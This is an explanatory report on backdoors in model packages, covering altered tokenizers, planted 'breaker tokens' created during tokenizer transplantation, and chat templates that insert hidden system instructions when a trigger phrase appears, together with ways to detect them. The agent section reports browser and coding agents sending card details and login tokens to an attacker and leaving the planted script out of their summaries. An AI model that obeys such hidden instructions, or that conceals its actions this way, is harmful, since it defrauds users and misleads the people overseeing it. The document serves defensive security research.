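For English text in GPT-2, the number of tokens per character rose from 0.321 to 0.681. A context window of 4,000 tokens therefore holds about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. Verma and Zhang assume requests of 1,500 characters and a price of $8 per million tokens, so the cost of 1,000 requests rises from $3.85 to $8.17. Tokenization took 8 to 40 per cent longer by their measure of the slowest requests.

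They say that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but their figures show this only for Chinese. The increases were 114 per cent for Chinese, 112 per cent for English and 75 per cent for Hindi. Hindi did have the largest absolute increase, from 0.875 to 1.531 tokens per character, so its users would pay the most for the change.

Ordinary tests may not reveal damaged merge rules. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) randomly shuffled the merge rules while a language model was running. The model still scored 0.617 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 0.25. An engineer who asked the model a few questions could easily conclude that the tokenizer was intact.

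Verma and Zhang recommend recording the usual number of tokens per character for a fixed set of sentences and investigating changes of more than 10 to 15 per cent. This would catch the damage in their experiment, but it would miss the swap of "deny" and "allow", which leaves the number of tokens unchanged. It is better to compare the exact token IDs that the package and the reference copy produce for the same sentences. This finds the swap if one of the sentences contains either word, and it can also reveal differences in the engine's code that a comparison of files would miss.

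They also deliberately changed the normalizer in a cloned copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model. A customer's harmless "yes" then led the system to download EICAR, a safe file for testing antivirus software. The demonstration depended on badly designed agent software, which ran any reply that looked like a command. The normalizer affects only the input, so an attacker also needs the model to repeat or act on the altered text. Changing a vocabulary string, as Divyanshu did, gives more direct control over what a tool receives.

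### Telling legitimate added tokens from suspicious ones

Developers often add tokens when they fine-tune a model. A base model that only continues text may need new markers for the start and end of a user's turn, and a model that calls tools may need markers around each call. Developers usually put these tokens at the end of the vocabulary or in slots the original publisher reserved. The fine-tuned model's tokenizer will therefore differ from the base model's even if nobody has tampered with it.

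Using the right reference copy removes most of the differences. A compressed version of a chat model should have the same tokenizer as the chat model, so the engineer should compare its tokenizer with the chat model's, not the base model's. The person who made the change needs to explain any differences that remain.

| Difference | Ordinary explanation | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| New entry after the existing ones | Marker for a chat or tool format | The redistributor claims only to have compressed the model |
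| New name for a reserved slot | Marker that a fine-tuner added | No fine-tuning took place, or nothing uses the marker |
| Different string for an ordinary word's ID | Wrong tokenizer, if thousands of entries differ | Only a few entries differ |
| Changed "special" flag | Correction by the publisher | The flag is on an ordinary word |
| String with a web address, command or piece of a tool call | Rare | The string could change what a tool does |

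An unusual flag isn't proof of tampering. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) counted the control tokens in each model's chat template and found that some repositories don't mark all of them as special. The engineer should therefore compare each flag with the publisher's version instead of expecting every control token to be marked as special. A special flag on an ordinary word matters because software that removes special tokens from answers would also remove that word, and losing a word such as "not" could reverse an answer's meaning.

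Each token also needs its own row of numbers in the embedding matrix. If the redistributor has added a token but left every tensor unchanged, the new token either has no row or uses a spare one. Spare rows are common because many publishers make the matrix slightly larger than the vocabulary. But a new token with an untrained row has no learned meaning, so the engineer should ask why it is there.

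### A token that becomes active in another model

An added token can be harmless in its original package but cause damage when someone copies it into a second model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this a breaker token in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*. Unlike the attacks above, this attack changes the weights, because the attacker adds an embedding row as well as a vocabulary entry.

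The attack exploits tokenizer transplantation. Developers who combine models from different families first have to reconcile their vocabularies. A tool such as mergekit takes tokens that exist only in one model, the donor, and creates rows for them in the other, the recipient. It describes each donor row x as a weighted sum of the rows for tokens that both models share, then applies the same weights to the recipient's rows:

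x ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

x̂ = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + …

Here d₁ and r₁ are the rows for the same shared token in the donor and the recipient, and x̂ is the new row. The method assumes that shared tokens have similar relationships in both models, and the attacker looks for weights where this assumption fails. In an invented example with two shared tokens, the donor's rows are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and the recipient's are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.2). With weights of 1 and −1, the donor's rows sum to (0.1, −0.1), which is close to zero, but the recipient's sum to (1.8, −0.2), which is much larger.

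A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's output row by the current hidden state. Liu and colleagues choose weights that make the recipient's new row resemble its average hidden state, so the token gets a high score in almost any context. They also keep the donor's row away from the directions in which the donor's hidden states vary most, so the donor almost never produces the token. The attacker needs only public models and public text, and doesn't train either model.

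To measure success, they generated answers to 256 prompts from each of three datasets and counted the answers that contained the token. They tested all 20 ordered pairs of five small models. In ten pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on one dataset and in no more than 5 per cent of the donor's answers on any dataset. Further tests brought the total to 65 pairs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the highest rate across the three datasets for some of these pairs.

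| Recipient | Donor | Answers with the token, recipient | Answers with the token, donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Ministral-3B | 100% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-0.6B | 87.9% | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | Qwen2-0.5B | 39.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2-0.5B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
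| Mistral-7B | Ministral-3B | 97.7% | 4.7% |

Success depends heavily on the pair of models, but an attacker can test many pairs before publishing a donor. The researchers attacked 13 models using Gemma-2-2B as the donor and a different row for each recipient, and the average success rate exceeded 99 per cent on eight of them. One donor can also hold several such rows, so the attacker doesn't need to know which recipient a developer will choose.

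The attacker decides what text the token displays. In the researchers' examples, one model repeated the token until its answer was useless, another put an insult in a maths solution, and a third added a tracking tag to a normal answer. Some of the attacks would be easy to notice. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 735 for Qwen2-0.5B with the Ministral donor after the attack, compared with 43 after a clean transplant.

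Liu and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning removed the effect. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The table shows how often the token still appeared afterwards. Ministral-3B was the donor in every case. Alpaca contains general instructions, GSM8K contains maths problems, and WikiText contains encyclopedia articles for the model to continue.

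| Recipient | Fine-tuning data | Alpaca prompts | GSM8K prompts | WikiText prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Alpaca | 3% | 70% | 99% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | GSM8K | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alpaca | 3% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 80% | 1% | 94% |

They conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps on prompts similar to the training data. This fits Qwen2 well, but the result for Qwen3 is more mixed. After training on Alpaca, Qwen3's rate was 14 per cent or lower on seven of the nine test sets with reported results. The LoRA matrices were in the attention and feed-forward layers, so training never changed the planted row. The researchers didn't test full fine-tuning, which could change it.

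Merging the altered recipient with a clean model didn't help. The clean model had no row for the extra token, so the merged model kept the attacker's row. In tests on two pairs with three merging methods, the token still appeared in at least 99.6 per cent of answers.

Magikarp, a scanner that looks for poorly trained tokens, missed the breaker tokens on its main test in all 20 of the small pairs. A separate test for unusually small rows flagged five. Comparing the donor with the publisher's original is more reliable. The altered donor has an extra vocabulary entry and an extra embedding row. If the attacker reuses a reserved slot, the matrix keeps its size, but the values in that row change. The engineer should make this comparison before the transplant, because afterwards the recipient contains thousands of new rows that no publisher has released.

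If the transplant has already happened, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often each token appears in the recipient model's answers before and after it. A harmless transplant should change the counts of many tokens slightly, while a breaker token's count should rise sharply. They also suggest giving the model an almost empty prompt and checking which token it is most likely to begin with, since this shouldn't be a rare one. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a summary of their work, recommends tracing the origin of every vocabulary change, but acknowledges that they haven't fully evaluated their proposed defences.

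## What an edited chat template can make a model do

The chat template assembles the final prompt and can add text that the user didn't write. Someone who edits the template can therefore give the model instructions that the user never sees, even when the weights, computation graph and tokenizer all match the publisher's originals.

### How a template builds the prompt

A template written in Jinja goes through the list of messages in a loop and writes each one out as text. In slightly different notation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, describe one turn of a conversation as:

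turn = b ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ e

Here b is the marker that opens the turn, r is the role's name, c is the message content, e is the marker that closes the turn, and ⊕ joins pieces of text.

Templates also contain conditions. A template may add tool descriptions if the application offers tools, or change the format when the user turns on a model's reasoning mode. An attacker's condition looks much the same. Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten lines for theirs, in templates that may be hundreds of lines long.

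The template writes the role markers, so it can insert text in any role. The system role is the most useful to an attacker. During instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, a model learns from conversations in which the system message sets the task, and it learns to give that message more weight than the user's when the two conflict. No software enforces this priority. The model receives a single sequence of tokens and can identify roles only by their markers, so it can't distinguish the application's system prompt from one the template inserted.

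Wang and colleagues found that their hidden instruction worked better in the system role than in the user role. ChatInject, a 2025 paper that Fogel and colleagues cite, similarly found that malicious text in ordinary input succeeds more often when it imitates a template's role markers.

Some inference engines run templates in a sandbox, which stops a template from executing other programs. The sandbox doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack uses only the conditions and text that every template needs.

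### An instruction that appears only with the trigger

The simplest malicious template adds the same instruction to every prompt. Wang and colleagues used one to tell the model to give a chosen label to any sentence containing a trigger, such as the letters "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie". They report success rates of up to 100 per cent in tests on five datasets, six open models and three closed ones. The model has to detect the trigger itself. Because the instruction is in every prompt, it can also affect answers to ordinary inputs, and anyone who prints a prompt will see it.

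Fogel and colleagues let the template look for the trigger. With T as the original template and T′ as the altered one, their definition is:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)) if u contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the list of messages, u is the latest user message, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the attacker's instruction. The prepend operation puts π in a system block at the start of the prompt, before any system prompt the application has set.

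The second line of the definition is enough to show that the backdoor is dormant without its trigger. A model package computes its output as decode(F(encode(T(m)))), where F is the loop that generates tokens. If u doesn't contain τ, then T′(m) and T(m) are the same text, so:

decode(F(encode(T′(m)))) = decode(F(encode(T(m))))

On prompts without the trigger, the two packages give the same answer as long as their samplers draw the same random numbers. This holds for every model and every hidden instruction, since the derivation depends on neither. An engineer could test a million such prompts and find no difference. Fine-tuning a backdoor into the model doesn't guarantee this, because it changes weights that the model uses for all prompts.

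The guarantee covers the prompt for a given list of messages, not a whole conversation. Suppose a user's first question contains the trigger and the second doesn't. The template leaves the instruction out of the second prompt, but the list of messages now includes the false answer to the first question, and the model may build on it. An engineer who saved only the second prompt would see the false answer without the instruction that caused it.

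The template ignores capitalization when it looks for the trigger but otherwise needs the exact phrase, so "Please give a precise answer" wouldn't activate a backdoor that looks for "please answer precisely". The attacker wants a phrase that the intended victims often type and other people rarely do. Fogel and colleagues suggest requests for precision for a question-answering service, and requests for references for a research assistant. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own instruction, to reach different groups of users.

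### False answers from 18 models

*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar Security, which sells AI security tools, first published the technique in July 2025 after trying it on one model. Pillar's researchers then worked with Fujitsu Research of Europe to test it on 18 models from seven families, ranging in size from a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion.

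They ran each model with the original and the edited template, and with and without the trigger, which makes four conditions. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions:

| Template | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Edited | 95.8% | 7.2% |

The other two conditions separately measure two effects that could also explain the difference between the first and last figures. The trigger is part of the question, and asking a model to be precise might change its answers by itself. The edited template might also damage the prompt even without the trigger. The trigger lowers accuracy by 1 point with the original template and by 88.6 points with the edited one, so 87.6 points come from combining the trigger with the edited template. On some models the trigger does have a small effect of its own. With the original template, it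 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 92.2 to 94.6 per cent.

The questions came from SQuAD, a public set of questions about encyclopedia articles. The researchers used 500 per condition and asked for one-sentence answers. When a question contained "please answer precisely", the edited template added an instruction to give confident, plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy across the 18 models fell from 0.896 to 0.148. The trigger alone and the edited template alone each changed it by no more than 0.017 on average. Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of only 0.002. Qwen3-4B was the clear exception, with an accuracy of 0.676.

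The false answers had the same form as true ones, so a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell that they were wrong. One model with the edited template said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a medical doctor, when the correct answer is a priest. Llama-3.1-8B, asked when Tesla moved to the United States, gave 1881 instead of 1884.

Fogel and colleagues say they normalised the text and counted exact matches with the reference answers, but a full sentence can't exactly match a reference of two or three words. They must have used a looser rule, perhaps searching for the reference within the sentence. Such a rule would mark some correct paraphrases as wrong, but it would do so in all four conditions, so it can't account for a fall of 75 points.

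### A planted web address

In a second test, the edited template contained an instruction to include a web address belonging to the attacker. The trigger was the phrase "include references if relevant", and a link would look natural in answers to the test questions. The address could be visible, hidden in an HTML comment (text that a web page contains but doesn't display) or written in Base64, an encoding that turns it into a string of letters and digits.

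| Form of the address | Average success | Lowest | Models at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 90% | 39%, Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 18 |
| Hidden in an HTML comment | 81% | 50%, Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 18 |
| Encoded in Base64 | 67% | 0%, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 18 |

In the other three conditions, no model produced the address at all.

The figures for the hidden and encoded forms are probably less precise than they look. The researchers report using 200 prompts per model for the hidden form and 100 for the encoded one, but every rate for the hidden form is a multiple of 5 per cent and every rate for the encoded form is a multiple of 20 per cent. With 100 independent prompts, it is very unlikely that all 18 models would have rates that are multiples of 20 per cent. The pattern suggests about 20 distinct results per model for the hidden form and about five for the encoded one. For an encoded rate of 60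 per cent, the paper gives a confidence interval of 50 to 69 per cent, but with five results the interval would be about 23 to 88 per cent.

This also weakens the paper's remark that the encoded form worked well in larger models, since the smallest Llama model produced the encoded address 80 per cent of the time and the eight-billion-parameter model never did. The rates for the visible form don't follow such a pattern, so these results don't cast doubt on it.

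### Agreement across inference engines

Fogel and colleagues repeated both tests with three models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger, accuracy on the factual questions stayed between 2.0 and 9.8 per cent for every pairing of model and engine. The rates for the planted address, which pool its three forms, varied more between models than between engines:

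| Model | llama.cpp | Ollama | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

On average, the other engines differed from llama.cpp by less than 5 points. The researchers expected this, because an engine processes the template before it runs the model, and any engine that interprets the template correctly produces the same prompt. Switching engines therefore does not protect against an edited template. This reasoning does not apply to engines that ignore the bundled template, as the older function in llama.cpp does when it applies one of its built-in formats instead.

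### Two demonstrations with agents

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, an earlier version of the paper, covered only false answers and planted addresses. The newest version also covers agents, where a hidden instruction can make the model take actions as well as write text.

The first demonstration used Qwen3-14B with browser-use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. The researchers asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop and gave it invented card details. The trigger activated when the latest message contained both "Card Number" and "CVV". These words appear when the agent reaches the checkout page, so nobody had to type them.

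In all four trials, the agent's first action on that page was to send the buyer's name, email address, postal address, card number, expiry date and security code to the researchers' server. It then filled in the form and completed the purchase as usual. In three trials without the trigger, the server received nothing.

Those three trials changed the task as well as the trigger. The agent had to recommend a T-shirt and was told not to put anything in the basket. The researchers didn't run the original template, reasoning that it contains no hidden instruction. Their setup notes show that the server loaded the edited template from a separate file, not from the GGUF file that a victim would download. The model receives the same prompt either way, but the demonstration didn't test loading the template from the GGUF file.

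The second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, with the model CodeScout-14B. The trigger was "make it production ready", a phrase a developer might easily type. In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a clean web application. In five trials with it, the agent tidied the project as asked but also inserted a script from the researchers' server into the web page, and didn't mention the script in its summary. When someone opened the finished application, the script sent out login data from the browser, including a token that gave access to the developer's coding environment.

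Four successes in four trials show that the attack can work, but give only a rough idea of how often it would. Using the same kind of confidence interval as the paper, four out of four is consistent with any true success rate above about 51 per cent, and five out of five with any rate above about 57 per cent.

### Two agent benchmarks

For better estimates, Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes from two public benchmarks on three models. One of them, AgentDojo, gives an agent tasks in a simulated bank, office, Slack workspace and travel agency, and pairs each task with something an attacker wants the agent to do. The malicious instruction is normally in an email or web page that the agent reads. The researchers moved it to the chat template and used "Please complete this task carefully" as the trigger.

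In the table, utility is the share of episodes in which the agent completed the user's task, and attack success is the share in which it achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | Utility, original template, no trigger | Utility, edited template, no trigger | Utility, edited template, trigger | Attack success, edited template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 35.0% | 31.7% | 15.7% | 60.9% |
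| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.4% | 51.1% | 34.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 50.8% | 42.7% | 19.2% |

Without the trigger, no model's attack success rate exceeded 0.8 per cent in any of the four settings. With the trigger, the rate varied by setting. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 78.6 per cent of banking episodes but only 22.3 per cent of travel episodes.

A victim might notice that something is wrong, because utility drops when the trigger is present. The agents in AgentDojo often abandoned the user's task for the attacker's, but the browser agent finished every purchase.

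The two columns without the trigger should be equal because their prompts are identical. They differ by up to 7.4 points overall, and by 19.1 points for Qwen3-8B in the Slack setting. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs. They also say that repeated runs on the same hardware give identical outputs, so either something about the hardware changed or the agent runs were less repeatable than those on the simple questions. Either way, differences of a few points in these results mean little.

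Agent Security Bench has ten settings, with 50 user tasks and 400 attack tasks. With the edited template, the trigger raised attack success from 3.5 to 83.0 per cent for Mistral-8B, from 15.0 to 33.5 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 7.0 to 15.8 for Qwen3-8B. The benchmark's checker sometimes records a successful attack when there was no attack. GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 17.2 per cent with the original template and no trigger, so the backdoor accounts for about half of its triggered rate.

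### Why Qwen3-8B resisted more often

Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate on both benchmarks. Fogel and colleagues read the records of failed attacks on the model in AgentDojo and traced most of the failures to the reasoning text it writes before acting. In about 46 per cent of the failures, the reasoning covered the user's task but not the hidden instruction. In 28 per cent, the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning and made no tool call. In 15 per cent, it tried to carry out the attack but got the attacker's account number wrong by writing too many digits in a long run of repeated ones.

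They conclude that the low rate is a by-product of how the model runs and not a safety property. This fits the failures caused by the exhausted token budget and the garbled account number, which a longer limit and a better number would fix. But those two causes make up 43 per cent of the failures. If every one of those attacks had succeeded, the rate would have risen from 19.2 to about 54 per cent, still below the other two models. The model rarely refused outright, so there is no sign that it recognised an attack, but in the largest group of failures it did not follow an instruction in the system role.

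The comparison between models isn't fair either, because Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B only had to copy a tool call written out in the hidden instruction, while Qwen3-8B had to compose the call itself. Fogel and colleagues expect that a ready-made call would close much of the gap, but they don't report testing this. The browser demonstration gives their view some support, since a larger Qwen3 model carried out the attack every time. The name of the template file in that test suggests that they had turned off the model's reasoning.

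### Defences against injected input

Fogel and colleagues claim that their attack bypasses the defences they tested "by construction", because the hidden instruction enters the prompt at a layer these defences don't reach. This is plainly true of some defences. A filter that scans the user's message before the template runs will find only an ordinary phrase such as "please answer precisely". Spotlighting, which AgentDojo offers, puts delimiters around text from emails and web pages so that the model treats it as data. The hidden instruction isn't in that text, so the delimiters don't enclose it.

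Other defences try to influence the model's behaviour instead of searching the input for the hidden instruction. Agent Security Bench includes one called instructional prevention, which adds a warning to the prompt that the model should follow only the user's request. Of the other two defences in the table, one puts delimiters around the user's request, and the other, called the "sandwich", repeats that request after each tool result.

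| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Instructional prevention | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 83.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.5% | 29.5% | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 16.3% |

Instructional prevention more than halved the rate for Mistral-8B. For GPT-OSS-20B, it removed 10 of the 18.5 points the trigger added. It had no effect on Qwen3-8B, and the other two defences made little difference to any model.

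The Mistral-8B result counts against the strict claim that the attack's design puts it beyond any defence, because the warning lowered the attack rate from about 83 per cent to 36.2 per cent. A lower rate doesn't by itself make a defence usable, since an agent that stopped completing any tasks would also carry out fewer attacks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that defences which look for malicious input can't detect this attack, and those which influence the model's behaviour protect against it unreliably.

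The claim also doesn't cover defences that run after the template. A filter that checks the finished prompt would have the hidden instruction in its input. A browser agent restricted to approved sites couldn't have sent card details to an unknown server, whatever its prompt contained.

Defenders can also use the template's position in the prompt. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes imitation role markers from the user's message and labels the rest as untrusted. They tested it on seven models, giving each 100 jailbreak prompts, written to make a model ignore its safety training. The average refusal rate was 61 per cent with the ordinary template, 69 per cent with this hardened one and 73 per cent with the hardened template plus a safety-minded system prompt. The models refused almost no harmless questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, though, the combination did worse than either measure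 alone. A hardened template protects against hostile users, but a redistributor can replace it.

### Whether better instruction-followers are easier to attack

The hidden instruction works only if the model follows it, so Fogel concludes that the training that makes models more helpful may also make them easier to exploit. He reports that models with high scores on instruction-following benchmarks had high attack success rates.

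This claim rests on SORRY-Bench, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and is at best an indirect measure of how well it follows instructions in general. The earlier version of the paper compared five models, rated them all "high" or "very high", and reported planted-address rates of 92 to 100 per cent. Because the comparison included no low-scoring models, it can't show that the attack works less well on them. The newest version repeats the claim but cites a table of refusal rates from the hardened-template experiment. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish a causal link.

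Their results for individual models allow a slightly better test, because three of the families include at least three sizes from the same or nearly the same generation, and larger models usually follow instructions better.

| Family | Size, in billions of parameters | Accuracy with the backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 19.2%, 10.2%, 7.2%, 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 72 | 17.2%, 9.8%, 2.0% |
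| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 11.0%, 5.2%, 4.6% |

In each family, larger models followed the instruction to answer falsely more fully. This agrees with Fogel's conclusion, but a model must be able to identify the right answer to avoid it, and larger models can do this more often. Producing the planted address does not require this ability, and the relationship with size is less regular there. Across all three forms of the address, Llama-3.1-8B produced it in 58 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the one-billion-parameter model, at about 60 per cent.

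The newer Qwen3-8B, however, resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5-7B, keeping an accuracy of 29.6 per cent against 9.8 per cent. In AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B completed the most user tasks with the original template and was the hardest of the three models to hijack, although it also had the harder version of the hidden instruction. Qwen3-4B planted the visible address every time but obeyed the instruction to answer falsely in only a minority of cases, so a model's vulnerability can depend on the payload.

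Separating the effect of instruction-following from the effects of size and knowledge would require training several versions of one base model that differ only in how well they follow instructions, then giving them all the same hidden instruction. Until that is tested, engineers have no reason to rely on a less obedient model for protection. Even Llama-3.2-1B, which produced the visible address least often, did so 39 per cent of the time.

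## Finding edited chat templates

A malicious chat template can run commands on the computer that loads the model, or just change the prompt. A sandbox, which limits what a template can do while it runs, blocks the commands but not the changes to the prompt, so an engineer has to examine the template to find hidden instructions.

### Code on the host and text in the prompt

The best-known flaw that let templates run commands, CVE-2024-34359, affected llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the library took the template from the model file's metadata and ran it without a sandbox to produce the prompt. A Jinja template can read the attributes of Python objects, and some chains of attributes lead from an ordinary piece of text to functions that run operating-system commands.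 Jinja's sandbox blocks the attributes that these chains need. Patrick Peng reported the flaw in May 2024, and version 0.2.72 fixed it.

The same mistake appeared in the inference engine SGLang two years later. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes it in *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates*. SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance, rendered templates without a sandbox, so a request to it could run an attacker's Python code on the server. SGLang's maintainers didn't respond while CERT/CC was coordinating the report. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. An engine is safe from such templates only if every function that renders templates uses the sandbox.

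A fully patched engine still accepts hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues write that static code analysis can't detect this kind of backdoor because the harm lies in the meaning of the added text, but they also propose a scanner that looks for suspicious structure. A program can find a branch that depends on the user's words without understanding the text that the branch adds, but someone still has to judge whether that text is harmful.

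### Extracting the template from the file

Suppose a repository offers two GGUF files of the same chat model, compressed to different sizes. The first contains the publisher's template. Someone has added two lines to the template in the second. In plain words instead of Jinja, with plus signs beside the new lines, it does this:

```
+ if the last message contains "haiku":
+     write a system turn that says "Mention a penguin."
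  for each message:
      write the opening marker, role, content and closing marker
  write the marker that opens the assistant's turn
```

An engineer who reads the template on the repository's Hugging Face page may never see the new lines. The page shows only the template from the first GGUF file (Fogel, 2025, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*), so an attacker can put a clean file first. Programs that request the template from Hugging Face have a similar problem. According to a warning in *Chat Template Editor*, a web tool hosted on the platform, the tool receives the default template of one arbitrary GGUF file in the repository.

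The engineer therefore has to read `tokenizer.chat_template` from the exact file the application will load. A GGUF file can have several entries that begin with that name, and the engineer should extract them all. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the data-analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson found separate entries for tool use and for text that starts the model's response. Extracting the entries doesn't require downloading the weights, because the metadata come first in the file. Hodgkinson fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file.

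However, the inference engine may not use the template in the file. According to *ggufdoctor*, an open-source program that tests chat templates, when a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama by default compares its template with 37 known ones. If fewer than 100 single-character changes separate it from the closest match, Ollama replaces it with one of 19 templates of its own. This can discard a small edit, malicious or not, though the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues tested did work in Ollama.

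Replacing a template can also cause problems. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reports that Ollama received the wrong template for copies of a Gemma 4 model from several large redistributors, although the GGUF files contained the right one. The template used by the running model can therefore differ from the one in the file even without tampering. To check what Ollama does, the engineer can have *ggufdoctor* pass its test conversations through an installed copy of Ollama and report any differences.

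### Comparing it with the publisher's template

Fogel and colleagues published a small program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their SHA-256 digests. If the digests differ, the program lists the added and removed lines. For the two files in the haiku example, it would show the two new lines.

The program also reports how similar the templates are:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both templates

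If the publisher's template has 10,000 characters and an attacker adds 300, the similarity is 20,000 / 20,300, or 98.5 per cent. A high score doesn't show whether the change is safe, so the engineer still has to read the added lines.

The comparison needs a reference copy, which is often hard to find. On 3 September 2026, the developer of *ggufdoctor* surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two from each publisher. The survey compared the prompts the templates produced, not the templates' source text.

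| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| No difference from the original model's prompts | 159 |
| Different prompt in at least one test | 26 |
| Original model no longer on Hugging Face | 59 |
| No original model named | 71 |
| Original model behind a licence agreement | 23 |
| Original model has no template | 21 |
| Not a chat model | 41 |

More than half of the repositories had no usable reference. An engineer could still find one for some of them by accepting the licence or working out which model the redistributor had converted.

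The 26 repositories with differences make up 14.1 per cent of the 185 that the survey could compare, or 26.8 per cent when weighted by downloads. The survey doesn't present any of them as an attack. Redistributors often edit templates to work around a fault in an engine or to add support for tools, and 20 of the 26 differed on a conversation that used tools. Four differed only on that conversation, so testing them with ordinary chat wouldn't have revealed the difference. One of the 26 was Qwen's compressed release of Qwen2.5-3B, which didn't match the template in Qwen's source model. These are the developer's own figures.

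Organisations also customise templates for their own use, so Fogel and colleagues conclude that comparison would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale, though they don't measure how many. As a rough estimate, if the 14.1 per cent figure held for all of the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, there would be about 25,000 mismatches to explain. Comparing the source text would produce even more, because it also counts changes in spacing and layout.

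Checking a single package is much easier, because the engineer has only one list of differences from the publisher's template and can ask the redistributor to explain them. A redistributor who claims only to have compressed a model has no reason to add an instruction to its template. A company's own system prompt should appear in every conversation, so a condition that adds it only after certain words needs an explanation. Publishers also correct their templates after release, so the engineer should check earlier versions of the publisher's file before treating an old template as suspicious.

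After accepting a difference, the engineer can record the reason and the template's digest. Only further changes to the template will then need review.

### Parsing it to find conditions on message content

Parsing turns a template into a tree of loops, conditions and pieces of text without running it. A backdoor's condition tests what the user has written, while most ordinary conditions test a message's role, its position or whether the application has offered any tools. This difference is a better sign of a backdoor than unexpected if/else statements, which Fogel's 2025 post advised engineers to look for, because ordinary templates are full of if/else statements.

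In the haiku example, the tree contains a condition that checks the last message for a fixed word. The branch under that condition writes a system turn that contains no text from the conversation. The trigger is visible in the tree, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. This is a major advantage over searching the weights for a backdoor, where even a good method may recover only one word of the trigger.

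Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner that looks for three things together: a loop over the messages, a condition that compares the user's text with a fixed phrase, and system text that depends on that condition. It would also look for wording typical of an attack, such as web addresses or instructions not to mention something. They say this scanner would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but that is a weak test because they wrote the files and chose the rules themselves.

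*c4nary*, an open-source scanner for GGUF files, already works much this way. It gives a warning when a condition depends on message content and a more serious "fail" when that condition also adds an instruction. It also checks for invisible characters and attempts to run code. Its reports list what it couldn't examine, so an engineer can tell a clean template from one the scanner failed to parse.

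Harmless templates sometimes check message content too. For example, a reasoning model's template may search earlier answers for the marker that ends the reasoning, so it can leave the reasoning out of the next prompt. The developer of c4nary reports that warnings about behaviour fell from 35 to 0.29 per cent as the rules were adjusted to real templates.

Anyone who knows a scanner's rules can write a malicious template that doesn't match them. Comparing the template with a reference copy would still show the change, so a scan should supplement that comparison. When there is no reference copy, a clean scan is only a partial substitute.

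### Rendering it on test conversations

The last check is to render both templates on the same conversations and compare the prompts. Rendering runs the template, so the engineer should do it in a sandbox on an isolated machine, after parsing has found no attempt to run code. *c4nary* never renders templates, because its developer considers even this too risky. *ggufdoctor* renders each template with Jinja2, the Python library that Hugging Face's Transformers uses, and with llama.cpp's own template engine. The llama.cpp engine runs as WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation.

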